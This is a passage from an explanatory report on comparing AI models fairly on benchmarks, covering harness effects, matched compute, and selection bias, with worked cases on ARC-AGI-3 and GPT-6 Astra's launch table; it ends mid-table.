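Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 in the shared harness but far better in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. Correcting errors in the marking then raised that score to 95%. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but the 36-point lead in Claude Code before the corrections is about 16 tasks. The team had assumed that one harness would serve all models reasonably well, and said this might no longer be true.

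They offered two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have begun to hinder stronger ones. If the models depend on their own harness, no shared harness can be fair to all of them. If CORE-Agent was out of date, a newer shared harness would solve the problem, but its scores would not be comparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, notes that its harness changed significantly in February 2026.

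The main objection to testing each model in its own setup is that the score then partly reflects the developer's tuning. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", meaning repeated adjustments that raise the score on one benchmark without making the system better at anything else. The usual reply is that the buyer benefits from the tuning too, which holds when the tested harness is the one on sale but not when the developer built the setup for the benchmark, as Google did with CoT@32 for Gemini Ultra.

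A model's own setup is also hard for an outsider to run properly. One harness in a study cited by *What Does a Harness Buy?* scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A company testing a rival's product may, without bad intent, build only the minimal connection and report the score as the result of the rival's own setup. The interface through which the tester reaches the model can also affect the score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one most testers use.

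### How often the two rules disagree

Several direct tests found much smaller differences between harnesses than the CORE-Bench result. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. To estimate the role of chance, METR randomly resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

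METR wasn't very surprised, because companies build these products for users who check in on the work, and the test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, even though nobody was there to reply. A developer's own harness may therefore not be the best one for its model on unattended tasks. METR's general harnesses aren't quite a single common setup either, since its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

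*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares both rules on long AI research and development tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness, and in an open-source harness called OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups. Kimi gained the most from leaving Claude Code. Its average over three attempts rose by 0.055 in its own harness and by 0.046 in OpenCode. Because OpenCode helped Kimi nearly as much as its own harness did, the gain seems to have little to do with Kimi's developer fitting the model and harness to each other.

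The reruns in *What Does a Harness Buy?* also suggest that many harness differences are small. On the 45 hardest tasks it used from SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the test. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were no more than five points, allowing for chance. The largest exceptions came from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight or nine points lower in OpenCode because that harness doesn't let a model continue an answer that has reached the length limit.

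These results conflict less than they appear to with Epoch AI's finding that SWE-bench Verified scores can differ by up to 15 points between harnesses. Epoch AI adds that harnesses matter most for weaker models, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven models in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three harnesses on the larger set.

The choice between a shared prompt and a tailored one will usually matter little for a reasoning model on a multiple-choice exam, provided both prompts work. Epoch AI found no clear difference when it changed the prompt for gpt-oss on such an exam. For an agent, the choice may matter a great deal or hardly at all, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance.

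### Which rule fits which claim

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the choice a mathematical form. They split the variation in agents' scores into several parts, including a part due to the model (with variance σ²_M), a part due to the harness (σ²_A), and a part due to the fit between a particular model and a particular harness (σ²_MA). Reliability is then the share of the variation that would persist if someone repeated the comparison under new conditions. For a ranking of models tested in *n* harnesses, it is

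σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/*n* + task noise).

For a ranking of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, it is

(σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA) / (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA + task noise).

The task noise differs between the two formulas but shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the important difference is where σ²_MA appears. In the formula for models it is only in the denominator, as error, while in the formula for systems it is also in the numerator, because a good fit between model and harness is part of what the buyer pays for.

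Suppose σ²_MA is half of σ²_M and the benchmark has so many tasks that task noise vanishes. A ranking of models from one harness then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and adding more tasks cannot raise it. With three harnesses, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to 22 agent benchmarks. Rankings of complete systems had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, and rankings of models between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, since the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had only two or three harnesses each, but the gap in reliability between system and model rankings is too wide for that to explain.

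The rule to use therefore depends on what the headline comparison asserts:

| Claim | What to hold equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | The setup, preferably several setups that each model runs in | Chat format and other adjustments needed to pose questions and read answers |
| Product A is better than product B | The tasks and the conditions of use | The whole setup, as sold |
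| A's best effort beats B's | The budget for finding and running a setup | The setup that each search finds |
| Models have improved since last year | The setup, with old models rerun after any change | Only the model |

Epoch AI similarly advises that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing what the frontier can do requires testing with leading products such as Claude Code.

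A launch claim often needs tests under both a shared setup and each model's own, because the company says its model is better and supports this with a score from its own harness. Both tests are also needed when a developer has trained a model for a particular harness, or when the lead is small enough that a difference in tuning could explain it. The company can call a model better without qualification if it wins both tests, but has to name the setup if the winners differ.

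Where the software allows it, the most informative comparison runs each model in both its own harness and its rival's. The four scores show how much of the lead comes from the model and how much from the harness, and whether either model depends on its own harness. Each combination also needs a second run, for a total of eight. *What Does a Harness Buy?* calculates that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a five-point difference about four times in five.

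## A second worked case: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of puzzle games. The same row of the launch table listed 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Astra played the games in a different harness from the other two. Google's Gemini Ultra launch had a similar mismatch, but the effect of the setup is far larger here and easier to measure, because the benchmark's maker ran Astra in both harnesses and published the scores.

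### The games and the scoring

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, in March 2026. Each game is played in turns on a grid, over several levels. It comes with no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while the best of the leading AI models scored 0.37%.

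Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, a completed level is worth

min(1, (*h*/*a*)²).

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns no bonus. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score, though the tester pays for the extra tokens.

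The Decoder describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median among players who completed the level. A score near 100% is more impressive if the baseline is the second-best player.

Anyone can play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but official scores for leading models come from a semi-private set. ARC Prize sends those games to AI companies' servers only if the companies agree not to keep the data. The public games are harder than the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*.

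### Two ways of remembering a game

A game can last for hundreds of moves, so a model's score depends heavily on what information its harness preserves between them. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model's private reasoning disappears after each move, so it has to record anything it will need later in visible notes. Astra developed a shorthand for these notes. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that on turn 5 it was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

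The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features that a model's developer built for its own interface. For Astra, these features carry the hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, they also compact it by replacing older material with a summary.

The Standard harness therefore produces a common-setup score, while the Provider Adapter runs each model in something close to its own setup. Neither produces a best-effort score. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such tools.

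### OpenAI's July experiment

Until late July 2026, Sol held the official record with 7.8%. Then Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On July 29, OpenAI published an explanation for Sol's low score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of Sol's confusion to the official harness. After each move, the harness threw away Sol's reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

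OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The model and the games were the same in both runs, so the change in setup caused the 25.0-point gain. A bigger memory probably doesn't explain it, because OpenAI set its own limit at 175,000 tokens, and its software turns the grids that fill most of the history into about one token per character.

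OpenAI said it trains its models with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. This is a good reason to doubt that 7.8% reflects how well Sol plays in those products. It doesn't settle how to compare Sol with a rival, whose developer may have its own memory features.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who wrote the surrounding software. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

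The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of its API could switch on. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could create a "parity issue", but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

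Chollet's rule handles the Duke problem well, because a setting that preserves reasoning contains no hints about any game. But the rule only determines which setups are legitimate, and two legitimate scores can still come from different setups.

The Decoder made the first mismatched comparison almost immediately, putting Sol's 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2% and describing Sol as ahead. OpenAI's own post doesn't compare the two scores. The harnesses differed, and the games almost certainly did too, since 38.3% comes from the public set and ARC Prize takes official scores from the semi-private one. The choice of games affects the score even within one harness. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

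Nobody can confidently convert Sol's 38.3% into a semi-private score. Adding the 25.0-point gain to 7.8% gives 32.8%, slightly above Opus 5's score, but multiplying 7.8% by the proportional gain of 2.9 gives 22.5%, well below it. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with similar settings.

Even the official scores for Sol and Opus 5 may not be perfectly comparable. The Decoder says ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered to Claude. If so, "Standard" covered two slightly different setups in July.

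### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and ARC Prize published the semi-private scores with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Setup effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
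| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters, and all six scores lie within about three points of each other, while in the Standard harness they range over 45 points. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A likely reason is that a model that has lost its earlier reasoning needs more effort to reconstruct it on every move, while a model that still has it can carry on. This doesn't explain why the Standard score at "low" is only half the score at "none".

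More effort usually made a run cheaper, and the Provider Adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level. A model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it, and each move costs money. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. A best-effort score normally costs more than an ordinary one, as Microsoft's did on MMLU, with 31 calls per question. Here the higher score cost less, so extra computing does not explain OpenAI's result.

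The 99.9% is still the best of six runs. OpenAI's launch table reports the highest score at any effort level, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. The other five Provider Adapter scores fall between 96.7% and 98.6%, so a rerun at "high" might well score a point or two lower. That difference hardly affects the comparison with Sol, but it would matter when comparing two models that both score above 97%.

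### The row in the launch table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a results table with columns for six models. For ARC-AGI-3, the table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with dashes for the other three. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

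The footnote describes Astra's run accurately, but it doesn't name the settings, say how much they add, or mention that Sol and Opus 5 ran without them. A reader could reasonably assume that Sol, which is also an OpenAI model, had run in the same harness. OpenAI knew the difference was large. Five weeks earlier, it had published a post arguing that the official harness made Sol look worse than it was, and it then used Sol's official score as the baseline for Astra's improvement.

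ARC Prize doesn't give companies its semi-private games, so OpenAI couldn't run Sol on them itself to get the missing score. But it could have printed Astra's 62.7% next to the other two scores, with 99.9% on a separate line.

The launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, on Astra beating the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. This figure comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the "high" run, which scored 99.9%. Both runs are impressive, so mixing them does little harm, but a reader who wanted to repeat the result would need to know that there were two.

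Several news outlets repeated the row without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

### Splitting Astra's lead

For each of the three models, the Standard score is available, but only Astra has a semi-private Provider Adapter score in OpenAI's table or ARC Prize's post:

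| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | missing |

So the lead can be split in only one of the two possible ways, with the models compared in the Standard harness:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7),

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2.

The model accounts for 54.9 points (about 60%) of the lead over Sol, and the setup accounts for the other 37.2. TNW's title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model, since most of the lead remains when both models play in the same harness.

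That conclusion holds even after allowing for chance. The semi-private test has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. If each game counts equally, the standard error of the difference between Astra and Sol is at most about 7.5 points. This limit comes from the formula for right-or-wrong questions, which gives the largest standard error possible for scores between 0 and 100%. The gap of 54.9 points is therefore more than seven standard errors.

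The other split requires Sol's Provider Adapter score, *x*. The model part is then 99.9 − *x* and the setup part is *x* − 7.8. Sol would need to gain 92.1 points to match Astra, almost four times what it gained on the public games, so there is little doubt about which model is better. For the setup to account for more than half the lead, *x* would have to be above 53.9%. That also looks unlikely given the July experiment, but it is possible, because a model that scores poorly in the Standard harness can still score well in another. At low effort, Astra went from 17.5% in the Standard harness to 98.0% in the Provider Adapter.

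Against Opus 5, the same calculation gives a less flattering result:

99.9 − 30.2 = (62.7 − 30.2) + (99.9 − 62.7),

69.7 = 32.5 + 37.2.

More than half of Astra's printed lead over its main rival in this row comes from the setup. Opus 5 also had plenty of room to improve with better software. TNW reports that in a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia, it cleared every level. (That doesn't necessarily mean a score of 100%, since the score also depends on the number of moves.)

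The model part can include more than general reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The same could be true of Astra's training, since Astra came out even later.

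### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. All 12 of Astra's runs exceeded that cap, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each and about $358,500 in total. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also limits the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all 12.

ARC Prize evidently made an exception or stopped applying the limit, but its post on Astra doesn't mention this. The testing policy still contains the limit, even though ARC Prize has updated it to describe both harnesses and link to the Astra results.

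Cost limits could affect the 54.9 points. When Opus 4.8 went over the $10,000 limit, ARC Prize announced that it would introduce a hard cost cap for each game. Spread evenly over 55 games, the $10,000 limit allows about $182 per game, while Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game. If ARC Prize cut off some of Sol's games for cost and let Astra continue, part of the apparent model effect comes from Astra's larger budget.

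The effect may be small. According to TNW, Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so the tokens in Astra's best Standard run would have cost roughly $10,400 at Sol's prices, just over the limit. Settling the question would require knowing what Sol's run cost and whether it hit a maximum. Chollet had asked for costs as well as settings in July, and this comparison shows why both are necessary.

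### Two labeled results

ARC Prize responded by keeping both harnesses. It explains that the Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize promised to report both results, labeled, on its leaderboard, though under its testing policy it only "may" report both.

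This is a sensible outcome, because each side had a good argument for its own number. Any developer can switch on the features in the Provider Adapter, which weren't made for these games and which ChatGPT and Codex use by default. For someone who wants to know what Astra can do in products like these, 99.9% is the relevant score. ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, and 62.7% shows how far Astra was from that. Neither argument justifies printing one model's Provider Adapter score beside another's Standard score.

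Results for newer models show how much the labels matter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) uses the results ARC Prize released on December 4. It reports scores in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, that score agrees with the Provider Adapter score in Faisal's article. The 97.7% listed for Fable 5.2 is therefore probably a Provider Adapter score too, especially since the model's Standard score is much lower.

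| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Setup effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probable) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 in the Provider Adapter. Neither lead is conclusive, because the smaller one is equivalent to little more than one game out of 55 and the larger one has a standard error that could be as high as eight points. Gemini 4 Argon is nearly tied with Fable 5.2 in the Provider Adapter but trails it by more than 30 points in the Standard harness, a gap too large to be due to chance.

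The benchmark can no longer separate these three models when they run with the Provider Adapter, but Gemini 4 Argon still scores clearly below Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness. A company could make its model look far ahead by comparing its own Provider Adapter score with a rival's Standard score. Any of these three models could "win" by at least 16 points against either of the others this way.

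## Matching compute and search effort when best efforts are compared

A tester can usually raise a best-effort score by spending more, though there are exceptions such as GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing two best-effort scores therefore means little unless both testers had similar budgets.

Comparing best efforts fairly requires matching both the compute the model uses on each question and the effort that goes into finding a good setup beforehand. A setup that samples 32 answers per question has to generate all 32 every time it is used. Trying 50 prompts on 200 practice questions takes 10,000 runs, but only once, and the winning prompt may then need no more compute per question than the other 49. Companies are more likely to publish the compute used per question, as Google did with CoT@32, than the effort spent on the search.

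### Compute per question

Suppose a tester asks one MMLU question in two ways, for a direct answer and for 32 chains of thought. Assume that the prompt is 800 tokens long, the direct answer is one token, each chain is 200 tokens, and the software sends the prompt again for every chain. At the prices OpenAI charges for Astra ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), the two compare as follows:

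| | Direct answer | 32 chains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| All tokens | 801 | 32,000 | 40 |
| Cost | 0.8 cents | 58 cents | 72 |

The 32 chains use 40, 72 or 6,400 times as much compute, depending on the unit, so a claim of "matched compute" has to name the unit. Each unit has drawbacks. Counting only output tokens ignores the history that an agent rereads at every step, and a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. Prices include discounts and profit margins. The number of attempts is an even worse measure for reasoning models, because a single answer can easily use 6,400 reasoning tokens, as many as all 32 chains here.

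### The AI Security Institute's study

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how scores rise with compute for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.

The main suite covers six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran in the same harness on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields). McFadyen and colleagues also reused earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other.

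In the main suite, each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the harness compacted long histories. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if an AI judge found that it kept giving the same one. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five more with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned).

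A run earned credit at its first correct answer and kept it, so the curves of score against tokens cannot fall. This scoring is generous when there is no feedback, because a model that submitted four wrong answers and one right one got full credit even though a user would not have known which answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

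They compared each benchmark's typical published budget with their own, much larger limit. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
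| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench gained its 1.3 points from a budget only 37% larger, so its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. FrontierMath's 11.7-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to fewer than one and a half of the 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

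The study counts a curve as flat when the last doubling of the budget raises the score at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models flattened within the typical 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. So were all ten models on one of the hacking benchmarks, where the limit was 50 million tokens. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro and HLE.

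On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early as the token budget grew, while those of later models mostly kept rising. A test with a small budget would therefore miss much of the newer models' lead. The same pattern appeared on TerminalBench and the larger hacking benchmark, where newer models gained more from each additional token once they had begun to solve tasks. They also tended to solve their first tasks at smaller budgets. Most of their advantage at large budgets came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Their token savings were less consistent.

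Two models can be tested with the same total number of tokens but with those tokens split differently across runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs raised the average on HLE from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with the short runs. A company could keep to the agreed number of tokens and still gain an advantage by choosing the split that suits its model. The HLE gain, like any pass@k score, also depends on someone recognising the right answer among the ten.

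McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, stating the rules for attempts and feedback, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets within a large shared range. Few published results allow such comparisons, since 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed gave no token limit.

The study used one harness and deliberately simple methods, so its curves are a lower bound on what better setups could achieve. It also tested at most 100 tasks per benchmark in the main suite, which makes the absolute scores hard to compare with published ones. Newer models may have seen some of the FrontierMath tasks in training, because those tasks are public. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, so the curves may not describe Astra or its current rivals.

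### Comparing two curves

Write *S*(A, *b*) for model A's score with compute budget *b*. The simplest comparison is A's lead at one matched budget,

*D*(*b*) = *S*(A, *b*) − *S*(B, *b*).

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, show how much the choice of budget can matter. They tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. Two of them scored as follows on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

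| Token limit | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | LLaMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 49.4% | 30.0% | 19.4 |
| 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% | 15.1 |
| 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% | −3.7 |

For a range of budgets from *b*₁ to *b*₂, a tester can average the lead:

average lead = [1 / log(*b*₂/*b*₁)] · ∫ *D*(*b*) d(log *b*).

The logarithm gives every doubling of the budget equal weight. With straight lines between the points in the table, LLaMA's average lead from 512 to 4,096 tokens is about 9.6 points. If the range starts at 1,024 tokens instead, the average lead falls to 5.7 points, so a tester should choose the range before seeing the scores.

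When the curves cross, an average hides the most useful fact, the crossing point, which here is roughly 3,100 tokens. The 3.7-point gap at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance, so a careful claim would be that LLaMA is better with tight token limits and the two models are about level with loose ones. The reversal is clearer on GSM8K, where LLaMA leads GPT-OSS by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens, but with 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS scores 94.9% and no other model exceeds 91.7%.

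The curves can also be used to compare how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS needed about twice as many tokens as LLaMA to reach 48% or 49%. For a buyer with a target score in mind, that may be more useful than the difference in points.

Some crossings happen because a limit cuts a model off before it has answered. Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length, had not finished 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions at 4,096 tokens, and each of those counted as wrong. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished at that limit, Qwen had the highest score, 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both measures legitimate, because a product may have such a limit. But a low score under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model can't solve the problem.

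A larger budget can also lower a score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), accuracy on competition maths problems peaked at about 12,000 reasoning tokens and then declined. If one model's accuracy peaks early, comparing both models at the largest budget understates that model's best score. A best-effort comparison should use each model's highest score at any budget up to the limit. However, picking the highest of several measured scores introduces its own error.

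### Why a reported maximum is too high

Scores in OpenAI's Astra table are "the maximum at any effort". This is a reasonable way to define best effort, but the reported number will usually be higher than the model would get if OpenAI ran the winning setting again.

Suppose a model has six effort settings that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves the score of each run up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 1 point. The expected value of the highest of *n* independent runs is then

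80 + *c*ₙ · *σ*,

where *c*ₙ is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.27 for six. The company would report 81.3% on average. A rival that is exactly as good but runs once would report 80.0% on average, and would come out behind six times in seven. (OpenAI's interface offers five settings for Astra, which would make the bias about 1.2 points. ARC Prize also ran a sixth, "none".)

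The bias shrinks when the settings differ in true performance. If one setting is ten points better than the others, it will score highest regardless of luck, and its score will be about right. Luck that affects all the settings equally, such as an unusually hard set of questions, doesn't add to the bias.

A standard deviation of 1 point between identical runs is realistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times in each of several setups on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which used three runs per agent, standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Marking can add noise even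 when the answers stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same set of answers three times, and the overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5.

A bias of about a point is enough to determine which model leads in some rows of OpenAI's table. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Astra scores 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%. OpenAI's rule also covers rivals' models, but some of their scores come from other testers, who may have tried fewer settings.

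The same bias affects leaderboards, where the best score is picked from many models instead of many settings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top score among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, is 0.9 points too high. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction, they picked winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it.

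The bias is sometimes smaller. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions. In their main results, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. But the reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so most of the gap is the difference between a good prompt and an average one. When they compared the selected prompt's score with its performance on new questions, the average error was only 0.22 points.

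A company can avoid the bias as follows:

1. Compare the settings on practice questions that are not part of the exam.
2. Fix the best setting and the number of final runs.
3. Run that setting on the exam and report the result, whatever it is.

If there are no spare questions, the company can rerun the winning setting on the same exam and report only the new score. This removes the luck of the original run, but not any accidental fit between the setting and those questions. Choosing the setting on one half of the exam and reporting its score on the other half removes both, but makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as large.

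Choosing the setting in advance is simpler. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Maximum effort may not give the highest score, but a lucky run can't influence a choice made in advance. More runs also help, though detecting small differences takes many of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

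### Equal compute is not equal effort

Two models can have the same token limit and the same number of runs while only one of them has a tester who knows how to use it. Developers know which temperature, harness and instructions suit their own model, and they have usually spent months finding out. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much this knowledge can be worth. They ran two coding models, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, at their developers' recommended temperatures in two harnesses:

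| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
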